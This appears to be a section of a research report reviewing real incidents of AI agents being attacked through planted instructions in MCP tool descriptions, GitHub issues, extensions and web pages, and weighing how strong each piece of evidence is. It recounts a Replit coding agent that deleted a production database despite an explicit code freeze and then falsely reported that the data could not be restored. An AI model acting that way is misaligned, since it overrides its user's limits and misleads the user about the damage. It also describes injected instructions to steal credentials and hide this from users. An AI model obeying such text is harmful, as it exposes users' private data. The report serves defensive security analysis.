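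The approval prompt was also misleading in the first of the two WhatsApp tests in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The hostile server first offered a harmless tool that returned a daily fact. It changed the tool's description the second time it started, and the host did not ask the user to approve the tool again. The agent never called the hostile tool, but when the user later sent a message, the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history was in the same message, but the user had to scroll right to see it, and Cursor showed no scrollbar.

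The second WhatsApp test needed only an incoming message, but the researchers had to rewrite the planted text before it worked. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. One demonstration is not enough to establish this, and in the much larger MSB benchmark, planted text succeeded more often on average in tool results than in tool descriptions.

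Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to GitHub's official MCP server. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public project. Instructions planted in one issue led the agent to read the user's private projects and describe them in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

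Claude Desktop requires the user to approve each call by default, so a user who read each prompt could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but it gives no figures and does not state which setting the demonstration used. Anthropic's later data on how often people accept prompts in Claude Code make the argument plausible.

None of the three posts includes a reply from a vendor. Invariant Labs did not consider the GitHub case a flaw in the server's code, and heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug in the server. The server did what the agent asked, using access the user had granted, so GitHub could not fix the problem alone. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes a proposal for an optional filter that would show the agent only text from people already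 allowed to change the project. DevClass called this crude because it would also hide many useful bug reports written by outsiders.

GitHub's closest public response was to announce in August 2025 that its server would check tool calls involving public projects for secrets such as passwords and access keys, partly because of instructions planted in public issues (GitHub, 2025). The check would probably not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, which exposed a salary and a plan to move rather than credentials.

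The security blog Embrace The Red published demonstrations of prompt injection in two of Amazon's coding products, Q Developer and Kiro. AWS's response, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), acknowledged that some commands could run without human confirmation. It added that the attacks required an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file.

Invariant Labs was selling software to protect agents when it published these posts, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results. The screenshots and the published record of the GitHub run are still good evidence that the attacks worked. The posts do not give the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot tell how often the attacks succeeded.

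### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into the official Amazon Q extension for the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add the code to the extension's public source. Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. Press reports at the time said the code contained a prompt telling Amazon's coding agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

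The attack failed because of a mistake in the attacker's code. AWS states that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that it changed no customer's systems. The vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), however, states that the code ran whenever the extension started, but that the error stopped it from calling the agent. It rates the severity as medium (5.1 out of 10). Amazon withdrew the version, released a replacement and told customers to remove any remaining copies.

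In either account, the agent never received the prompt, so the case provides no evidence about whether the model would have obeyed it. The attacker also had far more power than someone who sends an email or publishes a tool, because code inside the extension could call the agent directly, without waiting for it to read a document or a tool description. The incident is therefore best classed as an attack on the product's software supply chain that was intended to work by prompting the agent.

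### The Postmark package contained no injection

Two months later, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Someone had copied the code of a server that lets agents send email through the company Postmark and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the JavaScript package service. According to Koi, the first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server.

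Postmark said it was not involved and had not published its server on npm before the incident. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package. Deletion did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

In this case, the agent made an ordinary request to send an email, and the server's code then added the hidden recipient, so no model followed a planted instruction. The public record of the package, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), accordingly lists it as malicious code. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* wrongly reports that the added line "told agents" to copy the emails. Koi's own post correctly explains that the assistant could not detect the blind copy, but it confuses the matter by also describing assistants following instructions from a tool to add one.

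Because of this distinction, training a model to ignore planted instructions would not have helped. An approval prompt would not have helped either, even if it had shown every argument, because the call the user approved contained only the intended recipient. Checking who published the package could have prevented the theft, and a company could have found the extra recipient in its email logs.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi offered a rough estimate:

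1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi described this estimate as guesswork. Only the download figure is a measurement, and the calculation treats each active download as a separate organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports about 1,643 downloads and dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If those dates are right, the package had very little time to enter daily use at 300 organisations. Downloads also include repeat installations and automated copying, so the true number of users could be much smaller.

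### Poisoned tool descriptions in attacks from 2026

By 2026, real attackers were using tool description injection, although the main reports do not identify anyone who lost data through it.

In February, *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analysed malware distributed in npm packages with names similar to those of popular ones. Once installed, the malware added a hostile MCP server to coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The description of every tool on that server contained instructions for the assistant to collect login keys and other credentials, pass them to the server and not tell the user.

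The hostile server saved any credentials it received in a file on the same computer, but Raj found no code that would send that file to the attacker. The feature may have been unfinished, or the attackers may have planned to collect the file later. The malware also stole many other credentials without using a model, which gives some support to the vendors that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports.

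The malware also contained a destructive component, which was switched off in every sample Raj examined. Raj gives no count of infected computers and no example of an assistant that followed the descriptions. npm no longer offers any of the known packages.

A campaign in August relied more on tool descriptions. In *Deadbugz*, an investigation for Pillar Security, Fogel (2026) traced 23 pull requests to a single GitHub account, which had created them within 74 minutes. Most would have connected other people's software projects to a remote MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. The server returned harmless descriptions until an agent had made three tool calls. It then returned instructions to look for credentials and hide the search from the user.

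Fogel confirmed this behaviour by sending the server harmless text and reading its source code. The delay makes inspection at installation even less useful, because a reviewer who made one or two test calls would see nothing suspicious. However, none of the projects had merged the changes when Fogel reviewed them; they had closed 19 of the requests, and four were still open. The campaign is good evidence that someone tried to distribute poisoned descriptions, but it may have had no victims.

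Microsoft (2026) published a more detailed account in June, but its evidence is harder to assess. In it, a finance team builds an agent to help with suppliers' invoices and connects it to an outside server for checking bank details. The employee responsible for the service approves the server without a separate security review. A developer later changes the tool's description, instructing the agent to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to its request. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, gets a normal answer and does not notice that the agent has also sent the summary to an attacker.

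In this account, the approval covered the server as it was when the team added it. Nobody approved the new description or the call that leaked the invoices. Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed description before it takes effect, as with a changed system prompt. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, including access to financial data.

In its post, Microsoft presents the invoice story as an "attack pattern" rather than a confirmed breach. It writes that such techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but gives no count and names no victim. Microsoft also says it does not disclose details of affected organisations, so it is unclear whether this case happened as described. It recommends its own security products at each stage. The post is reasonable evidence that Microsoft has seen attempts of this kind, but gives little indication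 of how many succeeded.

### Replit's deletion of a production database

An agent can also destroy data when nobody has planted any instructions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

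The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

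This was an unauthorised action in the strict sense, since Lemkin had forbidden it. It involved no planted text, so a filter for such text could not have prevented it. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the conversation. An approval step outside the model would have held the command until he answered. Separate databases protect the live data even if a user approves a command by mistake, because the agent cannot reach that data.

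A user who believed the agent's false report might have given up on the data. Fayyazi and colleagues found false reports in simulated office tasks, but the data in this incident belonged to a real user.

Replit's case is not unique. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* contains 290 reports of damaged files. But such collections cannot give a rate, because no public source gives the number of sessions in which agents could have caused similar harm. They may also miss incidents, since people are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a small one, companies may keep their own incidents private, and users may fail to notice a leak, as Invariant Labs' WhatsApp test illustrates.

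### Counts of planted instructions

Several groups have looked for planted instructions instead of harmful actions. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. It first looked for phrases typical of such instructions, then used a Gemini model to classify each match by purpose, and had people review the results. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, including many articles about prompt injection, so the first step alone would have been very misleading.

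Many of the instructions that remained were jokes, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. Google found a small number meant to steal data and some that told an agent to delete all the files on the user's computer. It published one of the deletion instructions, which it considered unlikely to work. Most of the people writing these instructions seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

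The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the totals, so the increase could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also omits most social media, and a scan of public pages cannot find planted text in emails, private documents or most tool descriptions.

Security companies see some of this other traffic, but their figures are harder to interpret. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point Research interprets the rise as a sign of more indirect prompt injection, because long payloads are more typical of attacks through documents and agents.

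Check Point's summary page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, presents this interpretation in a headline as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections. The measurement does not establish that, since a user can also type or paste a long malicious prompt. Changes in Check Point's customers or detection rules could also have contributed to the rise, and a detected prompt may never have reached a model that could act on it.

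Other companies report individual examples. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a web page with text meant to mislead an AI system that reviews advertisements. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten planted instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Sewani writes that an agent reading such a page executes the instructions as legitimate commands, but their presence on a page does not show that any agent obeyed them.

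Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best count of planted instructions in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, because they give a total, state how much they searched and test whether models obey. They analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. Most of the instructions follow a few recurring templates, so probably far fewer than 15,300 people wrote them. About 70% were in parts of a page's code that browsers do not display. Their purposes included disrupting AI systems, manipulating reputations, protecting a site's content and detecting bots.

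Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models. The highest rate of compliance with the planted instructions was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models complied less often when the input kept the page's structure. Many of the instructions asked for something harmless, so even the 8% is not a rate of harm.

By a rough calculation, an agent that read 1,000 addresses chosen at random from this scan would have about a 1% chance of encountering a planted instruction. With a compliance rate of 8%, fewer than one such agent in 1,000 would follow one. Even then, an unauthorised action would occur only if the agent had a tool that could carry out the instruction and no person stopped the call.

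Agents' real exposure could still be much higher or lower, because they do not read pages at random. An agent that visits only a few well-run sites may never encounter an attack, but an attacker who knows what an agent will read can plant text there, as Invariant Labs did with a single issue on a public GitHub project.
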